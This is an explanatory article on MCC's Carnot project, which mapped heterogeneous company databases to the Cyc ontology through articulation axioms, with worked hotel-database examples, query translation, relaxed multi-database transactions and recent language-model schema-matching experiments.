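# The Carnot project at MCC: integrating company databases with the Cyc ontology

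## The problem of incompatible company databases and the plan of the Carnot project

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an industry consortium in Austin, Texas, ran Carnot, a research project on databases and artificial intelligence, from 1990 to about the end of 1994. The project's staff wanted to let a company query and update all its databases as if they were one, even though different departments had built them at different times and with different software. Their method was to relate each database separately to Cyc, a large knowledge base of common sense that another MCC team was writing by hand. A program could then translate a request from one database's terms into Cyc's, and from Cyc's into those of another database.

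Companies funded this work because their data had become scattered across incompatible systems. *Global Information Management via Local Autonomous Agents* (Huhns, Singh and colleagues, 1994) describes how specialist staff had for years kept corporate data consistent on central mainframes. Then the volume of data outgrew central storage, and users wanted to manage their own, so the data spread to workstations and personal computers. Copies multiplied and became inconsistent, and nobody had a view of the whole. Mergers and acquisitions made the problem worse because each new partner had its own systems. In a keynote to a workshop in Kyoto, *The irresistible move towards interoperable database systems*, Cannata (1991), a member of the Carnot team, argued that companies now recognised the data on these incompatible systems as a "strategic asset". Cannata also acknowledged that successful use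 of interoperable databases was not yet widespread in major applications.

Heterogeneous databases, as the field calls them, differ in their software, in their data model (one stores rows in tables, another stores objects in classes) or in the meaning of their terms, so that no single query works on all of them. Woelk, Cannata and colleagues, in *Carnot Prototype*, a chapter that describes the whole system, illustrate the difficulty with two travel databases named EAST and WEST. Suppose that a hotel has 120 rooms on its first floor. The two databases would record it like this:

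| Fact | EAST | WEST |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel's name | `name`, in the table `Hotels` | `hotelname`, in the table `HotelInv` |
| The floor | `story` = 1, in `Hotels` | `level` = "one", in the table `Story` |
| Rooms on that floor | `suitecount` = 120, in `Hotels` | `roomcount` = 120, in `Story` |

A program written for EAST might ask for every hotel where `story` is 1 and `suitecount` is above 100. The same request fails in WEST, which has no table called `Hotels`. To translate it, someone would have to rename the fields, change the number 1 to the word "one", and join `HotelInv` to `Story` on the hotel's identification number, because WEST splits the facts between two tables. They would also have to decide whether a suite in EAST is the same thing as a room in WEST, which can't be determined from either database's schema (the description of its tables or classes, their fields and the rules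 on them). Woelk and colleagues treat the two as equal in their example, though a hotel manager might not.

Some differences are harder to reconcile than differences in codes. One database may record a hotel's nightly rate where another records only a price category. "Rate above 200" then has to be translated as "expensive", and nobody can recover the rate from that word.

### MCC and Cyc

Ten American computer and semiconductor companies, among them Digital Equipment, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices, conceived MCC in 1982 to pool their research budgets. William Norris, the founder of Control Data, won partners by pointing to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a plan for a computer that would approximate human thought, according to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*. Each company paid $500,000 for shares and then paid more to subscribe to the projects it wanted. MCC was the first for-profit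 research consortium in the United States, according to *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, the IC² Institute's summary of a book on MCC's history.

Cyc began at MCC in 1984, when Douglas Lenat came from Stanford University to direct it. Lenat's team set out to write down what people take for granted, roughly the knowledge an encyclopaedia omits because every reader already has it. *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots*, in Tech Monitor, gives the example of an article on the heart, which need not mention that the heart is out of sight inside the body. The team wrote its entries by hand. Its members kept diaries of everything a person does in a day, visited shops, searched the Yellow Pages for the names of everyday objects and interviewed small children. Lenat told Texas Monthly that they eventually gave up most of these methods and relied on introspection.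 In 1991 Carnot's researchers put the size of Cyc at about 50,000 entities and relationships. Tech Monitor gave a figure of two million rules as Carnot drew to a close. The two figures do not measure growth, because rules are statements about the concepts.

Cyc represents knowledge using frames and slots. A frame stands for a concept, and its slots hold the concept's attributes and its relations to other concepts. The frame `LodgingOrganization`, which covers hotels, has slots for a name and a postal address. A chain of further slots links the organisation to its building, the building to its levels, and each level to the number of rooms on it. Slots also have their own entries. The entry for `postalAddress` records that the slot applies to agents and that its inverse is `postalAddressOf`.

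Cyc also divides its statements into contexts, called microtheories, and each statement holds within its own context. Carnot gave every database schema its own context, so the word "story" could mean a floor in a hotel's database and an article in a newspaper's without contradiction.

### The composite and the federated approach

Other researchers had worked on heterogeneous databases well before 1990. The Carnot team sorted these earlier methods into two groups, following a 1990 article by Peter Buneman, Susan Davidson and A. Watters.

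In the composite approach, an integrator merges the schemas of all the databases into one global schema and decides in advance how to resolve every conflict of meaning between them. Users then see what looks like one central database. Woelk and colleagues describe two drawbacks. The merged view may differ from the views that existing programs rely on, so that some of those programs no longer run correctly. The integrator must also rebuild the global schema whenever a database is added or changed.

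The federated approach leaves the schemas separate and gives users tools for sharing information among them. A user integrates only the portions an application needs and resolves conflicts as that application requires. Maintenance is easier, security is better, and inconsistencies between the databases can remain where they do no harm. But without a global schema as a guide, the user must understand the contents of every database to know what to include in a query. Each database must also keep some description of every other database it shares information with.

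With a global schema, *n* databases need *n* mappings, one each. Without one, they may need as many as *n*(*n* − 1), because EAST's description of WEST is separate from WEST's description of EAST. Ten databases therefore need 10 mappings with a global schema and up to 10 × 9 = 90 without one. An eleventh database adds one mapping in the first case and up to twenty in the second.

The Carnot papers rely on this count, but ninety is the maximum, needed only if every database shares information with every other. If each of the ten shared information with only two others, twenty descriptions would be enough. The count also gives every mapping equal weight, although relating a table of hotels to a general theory of organisations and buildings may well take longer than relating it to another table of hotels. Any global schema would bring the same saving, whether it was built for the purpose or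 already existed, so the case for Cyc in particular needs a different argument.

### Why Carnot took Cyc as its global schema

The composite approach required constantly rebuilding the global schema. The Carnot team kept this approach but used a global schema that already existed, Cyc. Integrators compared each database with Cyc rather than with other databases. Because Cyc was not derived from any company's schemas, it did not have to be rebuilt when one of them changed. In this role Cyc served as an ontology, an explicit representation of the concepts in a domain and the relations between them. Carnot's papers variously call it the global schema, the global context and the common ontology.

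The team kept existing programs from breaking by making the mappings work in both directions. Each mapping consisted of articulation axioms, which are logical statements that an expression in a local schema is equivalent to an expression in Cyc. An application written for EAST could still query `Hotels` and get hotels from WEST, and a new application could query in Cyc's terms directly. The team also extended the integration beyond databases to expert systems and models of how a business operates. It hoped to move business rules out of individual application programs and state them once in the common model, where Carnot could enforce them for every program.

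Huhns and colleagues called Cyc the best choice available at the time and gave three reasons. Its rich abstractions made it easier to represent groupings of concepts that a company had already defined. It had the knowledge representation machinery needed to construct and maintain a common context. And they judged it large enough to cover much of the real world and the subject matter of most databases. Cyc also contained descriptions of data models themselves, so an integrator could relate a relational table to a class in an object-oriented database as well as to another table.

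The third reason is the most important and has the least evidence behind it. Huhns and colleagues don't say how many of a typical company's database fields had a counterpart in Cyc, and their method had the integrator add any concept that Cyc lacked. It presumably also helped that Cyc was a project of the same consortium. The method did not strictly depend on Cyc, since the team wrote its own tool for representing ontologies, KRBL. *The Carnot Heterogeneous Database Project*, by Singh, Cannata and colleagues, reports that the mapping software could work with an ontology in either Cyc or KRBL.

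Four principles governed the design, in the statement that Huhns and colleagues give of them:

- Nobody should have to modify an existing database or move its data.
- Nobody should have to modify an existing application.
- Users should not have to adopt a new language to communicate with the integrated system, unless they want new types of information.
- An integrator should be able to add each database or application independently, and the mappings made earlier should not have to change.

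The first principle rules out the obvious alternative of copying everything into one new database and retiring the old ones. The first three principles together put nearly all the work into the mappings, because nothing else may change. The fourth is easy to satisfy when integrators only add concepts to Cyc, since no earlier mapping refers to a new concept. It is harder to satisfy when they revise a concept that existing mappings already use. In the design by Huhns and colleagues, the program that mediates for each expert system or other agent also updates that agent's mapping when the ontology changes.

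### The five layers of services

The Carnot team organised its software into five sets of services. Four form a stack, listed here from the bottom up, and the fifth gives access to all the others.

- **Communication services** connected machines across the networks that a company already had, such as TCP/IP, X.25 or IBM's SNA.
- **Support services** supplied network-wide utilities: directories, messaging, authentication and remote access to databases. They included the Extensible Services Switch (ESS), the distributed interpreter on which Carnot ran.
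- **Distribution services** split a request among several databases, coordinated updates and ran the agents, programs that acted for users, applications or databases.
- **Semantic services** related schemas to the global schema through a graphical tool, MIST. They also included tools that looked for patterns in data and extracted hidden dependencies between databases from old program code.
- **Access services** offered graphical interfaces and LDL++, a rule-based language for querying databases.

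The semantic and distribution services integrated the databases. The semantic services produced the mappings in advance, and the distribution services applied them to each query. The two lower layers consisted largely of published standards that the team implemented or connected. The exception was the ESS, a component that Woelk and colleagues describe as unique to Carnot.

### Sponsors, staff and publications

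PERA's *CARNOT*, a web page on enterprise integration, lists nine sponsors of the project: Andersen Consulting, Bellcore (the research arm of the regional telephone companies), Ameritech (one of those companies), Amoco, Boeing Computer Services, the US Department of Defense, Eastman Kodak, Eastman Chemical and NCR/AT&T. These software vendors, consultancies and large users of software wanted different things from the project. MCC also had a poor record of getting its members to use its research. Members left reports unread, and competing companies hesitated to describe their problems in detail. Carnot tried to address this through application partnerships, in which its researchers worked with a sponsor's own developers on one of the sponsor's urgent problems. Singh and colleagues explain that the partnerships were meant to give the user a prototype, give the researchers a test on real data,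 and help the vendors among the sponsors begin building a market.

The project grew out of two earlier ones at MCC, one on object-oriented and distributed systems and one on reasoning architectures, and its staff came from both databases and artificial intelligence. Michael Huhns, Christine Collet and Wei-Min Shen described the use of Cyc in the magazine *IEEE Computer* in December 1991. Huhns continued that work with Munindar Singh, Tomasz Ksiezyk and Nigel Jacobs. *Integrating enterprise information models in Carnot* (Huhns, Shen and colleagues, 1993) describes the method and its graphical tool. Shen also worked on finding patterns in data. Christine Tomlinson led the papers on the ESS, which appeared in 1992 and 1993. In 1993, Singh, Amit Sheth, Paul Attie and others worked out how to keep databases consistent when an update affects more than one of them.

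Darrell Woelk and Philip Cannata wrote overviews of the system. The shortest introduction is the four-page *Using Carnot for enterprise information integration* (1993), which they wrote with colleagues. *Carnot Prototype*, published in a 1996 collection, is much fuller and gives the worked hotel example. Singh and colleagues' 1997 retrospective, published after most of the staff had left MCC, is the main source for what happened at the sponsors' sites. The people who built Carnot wrote all of these accounts.

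## How a database was mapped to Cyc

An integrator mapped one database at a time, using MIST, the Model Integration Software Tool. MIST first copied the database's schema into Cyc as a set of frames. The integrator and MIST then matched those frames with concepts already in Cyc, and MIST turned each match into an articulation axiom. According to Woelk and colleagues, MIST automated the routine parts of this work and displayed the information the integrator needed for the rest. Its screen showed the schema before and after conversion, a graphical and a textual browser for Cyc, and the finished axioms.

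Christine Collet, Michael Huhns and Wei-Min Shen used three hotel databases, each built on a different data model, to explain the method in their 1991 *IEEE Computer* article. AAA was relational and kept its data in tables, while Fodor was object-oriented and kept its data in classes. Mass followed the entity-relationship model, in which a designer describes entities, such as hotels and floors, and the relationships between them.

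### Representing the schema as frames

MIST began by creating a context in Cyc for the new schema and filling it with frames. For a relational database such as AAA, the parts corresponded like this:

| In the database | In Cyc |
|---|---|
| The whole schema | A frame of the type `DatabaseSchema`, with a slot that names the schema's context |
| A table | A class, which is itself an instance of `Relation` |
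| A column, such as `phone` | A slot, which is an instance of `DatabaseAttribute` |
| A row | An instance of the table's class |

The rows themselves stayed in the database. They appear in the axioms only as variables, each standing for whichever hotel a query might concern.

This step required no knowledge of hotels. The new frame for `phone` recorded that it was a column of a particular table, and its connection with telephones was made later, in the matching phase. The conversion removed the differences between data models. For example, MIST turned AAA's columns into slots, and did the same with `HasFloor`, a relationship in Mass that linked a hotel to its floors. All three schemas then consisted of classes and slots, so a single matching procedure could handle them.

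### Matching the frames with Cyc's concepts

The next step was to find, for each frame in the schema's context, the Cyc frame with the same meaning. MIST started with the columns, comparing their names and any synonyms with the names and synonyms of Cyc's slots. It matched identical strings automatically. When several slots were possible, it listed them and the integrator chose one.

A few matched columns then helped to identify the table they belonged to. Every slot in Cyc has a domain, the class of things to which the slot can sensibly apply. Collet, Huhns and Shen gave the example of a hotel schema with the attributes `numberOfRooms` and `phone`. Both matched slots in Cyc:

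- The slot for `numberOfRooms` had the domain `HumanOccupyingStructure`, because buildings that people occupy have rooms.
- The slot for `phone` had the domain `Agent`, because people and organisations have telephone numbers.

Anything with both attributes must belong to both domains. If *C* is the class the table represents, then *C* ⊆ `HumanOccupyingStructure` and *C* ⊆ `Agent`. Several classes in Cyc met this condition, and the most general was `ServiceOrganization`. MIST could therefore use two matched columns to rule out most of the classes in Cyc, and every further match added another domain that had to contain *C*.

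The calculation produced too broad a class, and a person had to choose the right one, `Lodging`. More attributes of the same kind would not have helped much. A hospital also has a name, an address, a telephone and rooms, so a program that uses only the list of a table's attributes may not be able to tell hospitals from hotels. Once the integrator had chosen `Lodging`, MIST could use that class to help match the remaining columns. They probably described lodgings, so MIST had fewer slots to consider for each one.

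The result also depended on how Cyc classified things. `ServiceOrganization` could be the answer only because Cyc treated a service organisation as both a kind of building and a kind of agent. Woelk and colleagues use a later version of the hotel example, in which the class is called `LodgingOrganization` and a separate slot, `physicalQuarter`, links the organisation to its building. In that version the rooms belong to the building and the telephone belongs to the organisation, so intersecting the two domains would presumably no longer lead to the hotel.

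### Writing the articulation axioms

In the last phase MIST inserted each match into a stored template. The result was an articulation axiom with this general form:

`ist(Cyc, φ) ⇔ ist(S, ψ)`

Here *S* is the context of the local schema, φ is an expression in Cyc's terms and ψ is an expression in the schema's terms. The predicate `ist` stands for "is true in the context", so the axiom means that φ is true in Cyc's context exactly when ψ is true in the schema's. For the telephone column in AAA, MIST produced:

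`ist(Cyc, phoneNumber(L, N)) ⇔ ist(AAA, phone(L, N))`

In words, L has the telephone number N in Cyc's terms if and only if AAA's `phone` attribute gives N for L. A program can apply this rule from right to left to express AAA's data in Cyc's terms, or from left to right to turn a question about Cyc's `phoneNumber` into one that AAA can answer.

Many columns had no single slot as their counterpart. The `story` column in the travel database EAST, for example, corresponds to a chain of slots in Cyc, so the axiom in Carnot's abbreviated notation has a path on one side:

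`EAST::Hotels.story ⇔ GLOBAL::LodgingOrganization.physicalQuarter.hasLevels.level`

Under the mapping, a hotel has the value *n* for `story` in EAST if and only if it occupies a building that has a level numbered *n*. In logical notation, this condition is ∃*b* ∃*f* (`physicalQuarter`(*h*, *b*) ∧ `hasLevels`(*b*, *f*) ∧ `level`(*f*, *n*)), where *h* is the hotel, *b* the building and *f* the level. EAST doesn't store the building as a separate entity, so a program that translates EAST's data into Cyc's terms must assume that a building exists without being able to name it.

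The Carnot team took this notation from existing work on contexts. Woelk and colleagues credit the idea of articulation axioms to R. V. Guha, who worked on Cyc with Lenat and wrote about contexts in 1990. In a later note on the logic of contexts, Hayes names Guha and the computer scientist John McCarthy as the logic's originators and calls `ist` its central construction. Cyc needed contexts because its builders had found it increasingly hard to fit every rule into one consistent world.

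### What an equivalence implies about the data

Equivalence is too strong for most of these axioms. Suppose that an axiom equates "x is a hotel in AAA" with "x is a lodging". It correctly implies that every hotel in AAA is a lodging, but it also implies that every lodging in the world is in AAA. If a second axiom equates Fodor's hotels with lodgings, then AAA and Fodor must list exactly the same hotels. Nobody would need to query both, even though they were connected for that purpose.

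One can defend the axioms as statements about meaning. Woelk and colleagues describe the telephone axiom as relating the definition of an attribute to a slot. On that reading, "true in AAA" covers whatever would be correct in AAA's vocabulary, whether or not AAA has a row for it, and the contradiction disappears. But the axioms then don't specify which hotels each database holds, so a program can't use them to work out which databases are worth querying, or whether an empty answer means that no such hotel exists.

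Researchers soon found a more exact way to describe a source. Levy, Rajaraman and Ordille (1996), in *Querying Heterogeneous Information Sources Using Source Descriptions*, presented the Information Manifold, a system that answered questions from more than 100 sources on the web. They too described each source in terms of a common schema, but they used containment (⊆) where Carnot used equivalence, because, as they pointed out, no database of cars for sale contains every car for sale. A description could also state which part of the subject a source covered. One of their examples is a database of vintage cars:

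`V(c) ⊆ CarForSale(c), Year(c, y), y ≤ 1950`

Every entry in this source is a car for sale made in 1950 or earlier, but the source may not list all such cars. When a user asks for sports cars made since 1992, the program can skip this source because it has no cars made after 1950.

These descriptions made query planning harder. A program can replace an expression with an equivalent one, but with containments it must search for combinations of sources whose answers are certain to be correct, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. For a question about films featuring Tom Hanks, Levy and colleagues calculated that an unpruned search over 100 sources would consider more than a million plans. Their algorithm first discarded irrelevant sources using the descriptions, which were still all written by hand, and then considered only 26 plans.

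Lenzerini (2002), in *Data Integration*, a survey of the theory, set out the possible relationships between a source and the global schema. Applied to AAA, they are:

| Type of source | Logical form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | hotel in AAA(x) → lodging(x) | Everything AAA lists is a lodging, but AAA may omit some lodgings |
| Complete | lodging(x) → hotel in AAA(x) | AAA omits no lodging, but may list other things as well |
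| Exact | hotel in AAA(x) ↔ lodging(x) | AAA lists every lodging and nothing else |

Carnot's axioms treat a source as exact, but a hotel guide is at best sound. Lenzerini notes that researchers usually assume a source is sound unless someone has specified otherwise. The survey does support the rest of Carnot's plan. It recommends describing each source in terms of an independent global schema when that schema is stable, notably when it is an ontology, because adding a source then requires only a new description. Carnot's designers therefore chose a sensible structure for the mappings, and could have fixed the logical fault by allowing one-way implications in the templates.

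### The limits of matching and the labour it took

Collet, Huhns and Shen acknowledged that comparing names was too weak a method. One of their hotel schemas had an attribute called `other`, and a dictionary of synonyms cannot show what such a column contains. Woelk and colleagues list richer evidence that an integrator could use: the data itself, definitions of the names, designers' comments, rules on permitted values and company policies on using the database. But the automatic matching they describe compares only names and synonyms, then uses the schema's structure to narrow the choices. The other evidence presumably helped the person at the screen more than it helped the program. Woelk and colleagues give no figures for how many matches MIST found unaided.

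Databases and Cyc could also divide up the same facts differently. A concept may be an attribute in a database and a class in Cyc, and then the two frames aren't equivalent even if they have the same name. Sometimes Cyc had no counterpart for a database concept, and the integrator had to add concepts until Cyc contained at least as much about the subject as the schema did. Otherwise Cyc could not represent what the database's contents meant. Woelk and colleagues present this as a benefit because later integrators could reuse the additions, but the first integrator had to extend a knowledge base that someone else had designed. Collet, Huhns and Shen also found that Cyc's size made it difficult to use. An integrator had to find the right frame among tens of thousands, and to know Cyc well enough to be sure when a concept was missing.

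The people who maintained Cyc had much the same experience over a longer period. In *Mapping Ontologies into Cyc*, Reed and Lenat (2002) described about fifteen years of connecting other vocabularies to it. Cyc by then had more than 100,000 terms and a million hand-written assertions, but they reported that mapping still required trained ontologists to talk with subject experts. They found that most of the work was in the middle and lower levels of the ontology, which contain a field's specialised vocabulary. A general theory of organisations and buildings therefore saves an integrator less effort than one might expect, because most of the work is on concepts such as room types and rate codes.

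Reed and Lenat's largest failure was in maintaining links between Cyc and the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites with over 400,000 categories. With commercial sponsorship, Cyc's staff linked more than 10,000 of the categories, using software that guided them through each link. The directory's editors kept reorganising it, which changed the categories' identifiers each time. Reed and Lenat called the burden of repairing the links "insurmountable" and removed them from Cyc. Carnot was vulnerable to the same problem, since somebody had to redo a database's mapping whenever its schema changed.

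Cyc's later mapping vocabulary also allowed inexact matches. One predicate marks an outside term as synonymous with a Cyc concept, and another marks it as overlapping with one. The medical heading "Mesenteric Veins", for example, overlaps with Cyc's concept of the inferior mesenteric vein. Reed and Lenat argued that harder cases require a full logical axiom. They hoped to replace the ontologists with programs that would question a chemist or a tank commander in ordinary English, but expected these programs to work best on subjects close to those Cyc already covered.

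### Schema matching with language models

Language models have made matching by meaning much easier because they can relate `suitecount` to `roomcount` without a list of synonyms. They still have difficulty with `other` when they are given only the column. In *ConStruM*, Chen, Zhang and Jagadish (2026) tested this with the questionnaires of two long-running American household surveys. They chose questions whose wording recurs almost unchanged elsewhere in the same questionnaire, and asked GPT-5.4 to find each one in a later year's survey. The model chose correctly in 51.6% of 415 cases when it was given only the descriptions of the question and of the candidates. Accuracy rose to 95.4% when it also received summaries of the surrounding sections and notes on how similar questions differed. Selecting the relevant context in this way helped more than supplying both questionnaires in full, which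 produced 84.3%.

Most databases are less confusing than that. Chen and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4.1, on a benchmark for mapping a hospital database to a common medical schema. Accuracy was 61.3% without the extra context and 61.9% with it, which was not a significant difference.

A more recent experiment covers a wider range of databases. In *No Fixed Configuration Is Best* (2026), Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram of Tessera Labs assembled 41 matching tasks from medicine, accounting, geography and other fields, with known answers for 3,162 columns. Their system used Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, to match each column with one in a target schema. By default, it first assigned each source table to one target table, then looked for matches only in that table and the tables linked to it. MIST relied on a similar assumption when it used a matched table to limit the choices for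 its columns.

The assumption raised accuracy by 30 percentage points on a task with hospital records but lowered it by 52 points on a task where one source table drew on several target tables. Average accuracy was 83.1% without the assumption and 75.7% with it. Kirlik and colleagues then ran the system both ways and had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, choose between the answers for the 26% of columns where they differed. This gave the right answer for 91.5% of columns and cost about one cent per column. A company that depends on the results would still need someone to check them, but checking a proposed match takes much less time than finding one in Cyc.

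These experiments match one schema with another. Carnot's task was harder because a database and an ontology describe the world at different levels of detail, as EAST's `story` column and its chain of slots illustrate. In *Surprising Effectiveness of Self-Demonstrations in Enhancing Schema-Ontology Mapping with LLMs*, Thombre, Patwardhan and Sarawagi (2026) studied mapping databases to ontologies, using three databases on conferences, geography and the Norwegian oil industry. The oil database had 70 tables and about 1,000 columns, and its ontology had 300 classes. The researchers scored each mapping by running test queries through it and comparing the results with the correct ones. An F1 score of 1 means that every query returned exactly the right data.

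When Thombre and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for the whole mapping in one step, it scored 0.10. The best older system, which compares the spelling of names, scored 0.31. They reached 0.56 with Gemini by dividing the work into stages much like those in MIST. The model matched classes with tables, looked for each class's properties in those tables and their neighbours, and then wrote the database queries to fetch the data. Before each stage, it wrote worked examples from a list of common patterns. Without these examples, the score fell to 0.38. Gemini 2.0 Flash was several generations old when they published, so current models would probably do better.

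Properties that hold data values remain difficult to map. In the oil database, the system got 157 of 213 such properties wrong, compared with 46 of 134 classes. It did not have enough information to get some of these properties right. For example, one column records the depth at which a rock sample begins, in metres in some rows and in feet in others. The correct mapping converts the feet to metres, but the ontology does not specify a unit.

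## How queries and updates ran across the mapped databases

The Distributed Semantic Query and Transaction Manager (DSQTM) applied the articulation axioms whenever someone used the integrated databases. An application sent it one request in SQL, the standard query language for relational databases. The DSQTM found the other databases with relevant data, wrote a request for each and combined the answers. Woelk and colleagues built it on OMNIBASE, an earlier system for querying several databases at once. They added a module that applied the axioms and another that kept the databases consistent after an update.

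### Translating a query from EAST to WEST

The travel databases EAST and WEST again serve as the example. A user of EAST wants hotels with more than 100 suites on the first floor:

```
SELECT name, story FROM Hotels
WHERE story = 1 AND suitecount > 100
```

The DSQTM parsed this into a query graph, in which each node represented a table together with the columns to return and the conditions on its rows. At first the graph had a single node, `Hotels`. Extending it to WEST took seven axioms:

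| Axiom | In the database | In Cyc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `EAST::Hotels.name` | `LodgingOrganization.name` |
| 2 | `EAST::Hotels.story` | `LodgingOrganization.physicalQuarter.hasLevels.level` |
| 3 | `EAST::Hotels.suitecount` | `LodgingOrganization.physicalQuarter.hasLevels.rooms` |
| 6 | `WEST::HotelInv.hotelname` | `LodgingOrganization.name` |
| 7 | `WEST::Story.level` | `LevelOfABuilding.level` |
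| 8 | `WEST::HotelInv.id ⋈ Story.id` | `LodgingOrganization.physicalQuarter.hasLevels` |
| 9 | `WEST::Story.roomcount` | `LevelOfABuilding.rooms` |

The symbol ⋈ stands for a join, which pairs the rows of two tables that have the same identification number. The DSQTM translated the query piece by piece:

- `name` became `hotelname`, because axioms 1 and 6 relate both columns to the same slot in Cyc.
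- `story` corresponds to a path of three slots in axiom 2, and no single WEST axiom matches the whole path. The DSQTM combined axiom 8, which covers the path as far as the building's levels, with axiom 7, which covers the level's number.
- `suitecount > 100` became `roomcount > 100` in the same way, through axioms 3, 8 and 9.

The floor number also needed converting, since WEST writes floors as words. An axiom could carry a value map, a table of corresponding values, and the maps on axioms 2 and 7 turned `story = 1` into `level = "one"`. Woelk and colleagues draw the result as a graph. Written as SQL, the new request to WEST is:

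```
SELECT hotelname, level FROM HotelInv, Story
WHERE HotelInv.id = Story.id
  AND level = 'one' AND roomcount > 100
```

The expanded graph applies both conditions to the same row of `Story`. This affects the answer because axioms 2 and 3, taken separately, require only that the hotel has some level numbered 1 and some level with more than 100 rooms. A hotel with 20 rooms on the first floor and 150 on the second would satisfy both.

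Axioms 3 and 9 together equate suites in EAST with rooms in WEST. If the two are different, a WEST hotel with 120 single rooms and no suites will appear in the answer as a hotel with more than 100 suites. The request is valid SQL and WEST answers it normally, so the user gets no error message. A missing value map can also produce a wrong answer without an error. The DSQTM copied `> 100` unchanged because that path had no map, and it would have done so even if the columns had held prices in different currencies.

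Users could limit the expansion by choosing which axioms applied to a query, a set that Woelk and colleagues call a semantic closure. With only EAST's axioms in the closure, the query stayed in EAST, and adding WEST's axioms extended it to WEST. Their example also has a third database, EUROPE, which records each hotel's name and price category but nothing about floors. A query to EUROPE could therefore only retrieve the names of all its hotels, and their expanded query leaves that database out. To choose a closure well, a user had to know which axioms were loose and which databases lacked the relevant columns, although the global schema was supposed to make much of that knowledge unnecessary.

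### Converting values and merging results

Value maps had to work on the values in a query's conditions, the values in an update and the values a database returned. Huhns and Singh, in *Managing Heterogeneous Transaction Workflows with Cooperating Agents*, give the example of a search for products that cost 125.75 francs in a table that stores prices in dollars. The system has to convert the price to dollars before it can run the search.

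They also show where conversion fails. Their hotel table has three price categories, which the value map relates to ranges on Cyc's scale of costs: "cheap" is below 50, "moderate" is from 50 up to 100, and "deluxe" is above 100. The table lists Motel6 as moderate. Suppose that someone raises its rate by 10%. The range becomes 55 to 110, which straddles two categories, so the system cannot determine what to write back to the table. If the rate doubles instead, the range becomes 100 to 200 and the new category is "deluxe". (The published map has no category for a rate of exactly 100.)

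Huhns and Singh's remedy was to make the common representation finer than any of the local ones, so that converting data into it loses nothing. They acknowledged that some operations remain ambiguous. For example, updating Motel6's category requires information that was never in the database, and a finer scale in Cyc cannot supply it.

Once the answers came back, the DSQTM had to merge them. In 1991 the Carnot team had not yet solved the problem of merging results of different types and formats, such as rows from one database and objects from another, or a number from one and a word from another. Value maps dealt with the codes. In the team's later demonstration system, the graphical interface turned the merged results into objects of a single kind, which users saw as icons. The hotel example doesn't address how to decide whether a Sheraton listed in both EAST and WEST is one hotel or two.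 The axioms provide no way to tell, because they equate columns, not individual hotels.

### Running the requests at several sites

After expanding a query, the DSQTM planned the order of the joins and how intermediate results would move between machines. It then generated a script for each site. The Extensible Services Switch (ESS) ran these scripts, which issued the local request, converted values and controlled the flow of data to and from the site.

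The ESS was an interpreter for Rosette, a language that MCC had developed over five years of research on parallel and distributed computing. Rosette followed the actor model, in which a program consists of many small units, called actors, that run at the same time and send each other messages without waiting for replies. Steps run concurrently unless the programmer specifies that one depends on another. This suits a query to several databases, because EAST and WEST can search at the same time and only the merging has to wait for both.

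Typically one ESS ran on each machine as a single process, with an actor for each activity. The usual alternative at the time, a shell script, started a new operating-system process for every nested activity and could use up much of the machine's capacity. A programmer could send a Rosette expression to another site for evaluation, along with whatever surrounding data it needed. Sites exchanged messages through a "tree space", a shared area where one program posts a message and another collects it by matching a pattern. Singh and colleagues considered Rosette exceptional for its time, though they noted that by about 1996 products such as Java offered many of these features.

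The team wrote much of the DSQTM in C and C++ and wrapped it as a Rosette actor. The actor accepted the same commands as an ordinary database server, such as those to connect, begin a transaction or run a query, so an application could use it much like a single database.

MCC publicly tested part of this design in July 1991. Fifteen members of the SQL Access Group, a consortium working on common standards for database access, connected their products in a demonstration based on a travel agency. Each server held the bookings for one location. MCC's program usually split a user's query among two or three servers, ran the parts concurrently and combined the results into one answer. The demonstration showed that queries could reach several vendors' databases through a shared protocol. It was a weaker test of the axioms because the team did not connect its hotel guide, Fodor, through semantic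 expansion until afterwards.

### Updating several databases without a single transaction

Updates were harder because a partial failure could leave the databases inconsistent with one another. Within one database, a transaction ensures that either all its changes take effect or none do. Two-phase commit is the standard method for extending this guarantee to several databases. A coordinator first has each database prepare its change and hold it ready. If all of them succeed, the coordinator has them commit, which makes the changes permanent. Otherwise, they all abort.

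Singh and Huhns explain in *Automating Workflows for Service Provisioning* why Carnot could not rely on two-phase commit. The coordinator needs access to the state in which a transaction is ready but has not committed, and most commercial databases did not expose it. The Carnot team had also ruled out modifying the databases. Even where two-phase commit was possible, it was slow over a network.

Carnot used relaxed transactions, in which each database committed its own change separately, so the databases could disagree for a time. If a change turned out to be wrong, the system ran a compensating transaction to reverse its effect. Someone who understood the business had to define that transaction, because the right way to reverse a change depends on what the change means.

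Woelk and colleagues illustrate this with the deletion of a travel booking. One database has a row for every booking, and another keeps a count of each travel agent's bookings, which should equal the number of rows. If the count falls below a set value, an icon on the screen should flash red. An application requests only the deletion. The DSQTM then consults the declarative resource constraint base, which stores rules about dependencies between databases, and adds the other tasks. The four tasks are to delete the booking, lower the count, raise the count and update the alarm.

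The rules refer to four events in the life of each task: it starts, finishes its work, commits or aborts. Johannes Klein had proposed two primitives for relating such events in 1991:

- *e*₁ → *e*₂ means that if *e*₁ occurs, *e*₂ must also occur, in either order.
- *e*₁ < *e*₂ means that if both occur, *e*₁ must come before *e*₂.

With the names written out, the five rules for the example are:

| Rule | Meaning |
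|---|---|
| start(delete) → start(lower) | Deleting a booking requires an attempt to lower the count |
| (abort(delete) < done(lower)) → abort(lower) | If the deletion aborts before the lowering is done, the lowering aborts too |
| (abort(delete) ∧ commit(lower)) → start(raise) | If the deletion aborts but the lower count has committed, raise the count again |
| commit(lower) → start(alarm) | Update the alarm after lowering the count |
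| commit(raise) → start(alarm) | Update the alarm after raising the count |

Suppose an agent has 12 bookings and the alarm goes off below 12. The system starts deleting a booking and lowering the count at the same time. The update lowering the count to 11 commits, and the icon turns red. Then the deletion aborts, so there are still 12 bookings. The third rule in the table starts the task that raises the count back to 12, and the last rule updates the alarm again, which clears it. Anyone who looks at the count in the meantime sees the wrong number.

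The compensating task adds one to the count, which is safer than restoring the old value of 12. If someone successfully deleted another booking in the meantime, there would be 11 bookings and a count of 10, so adding one would give the correct total.

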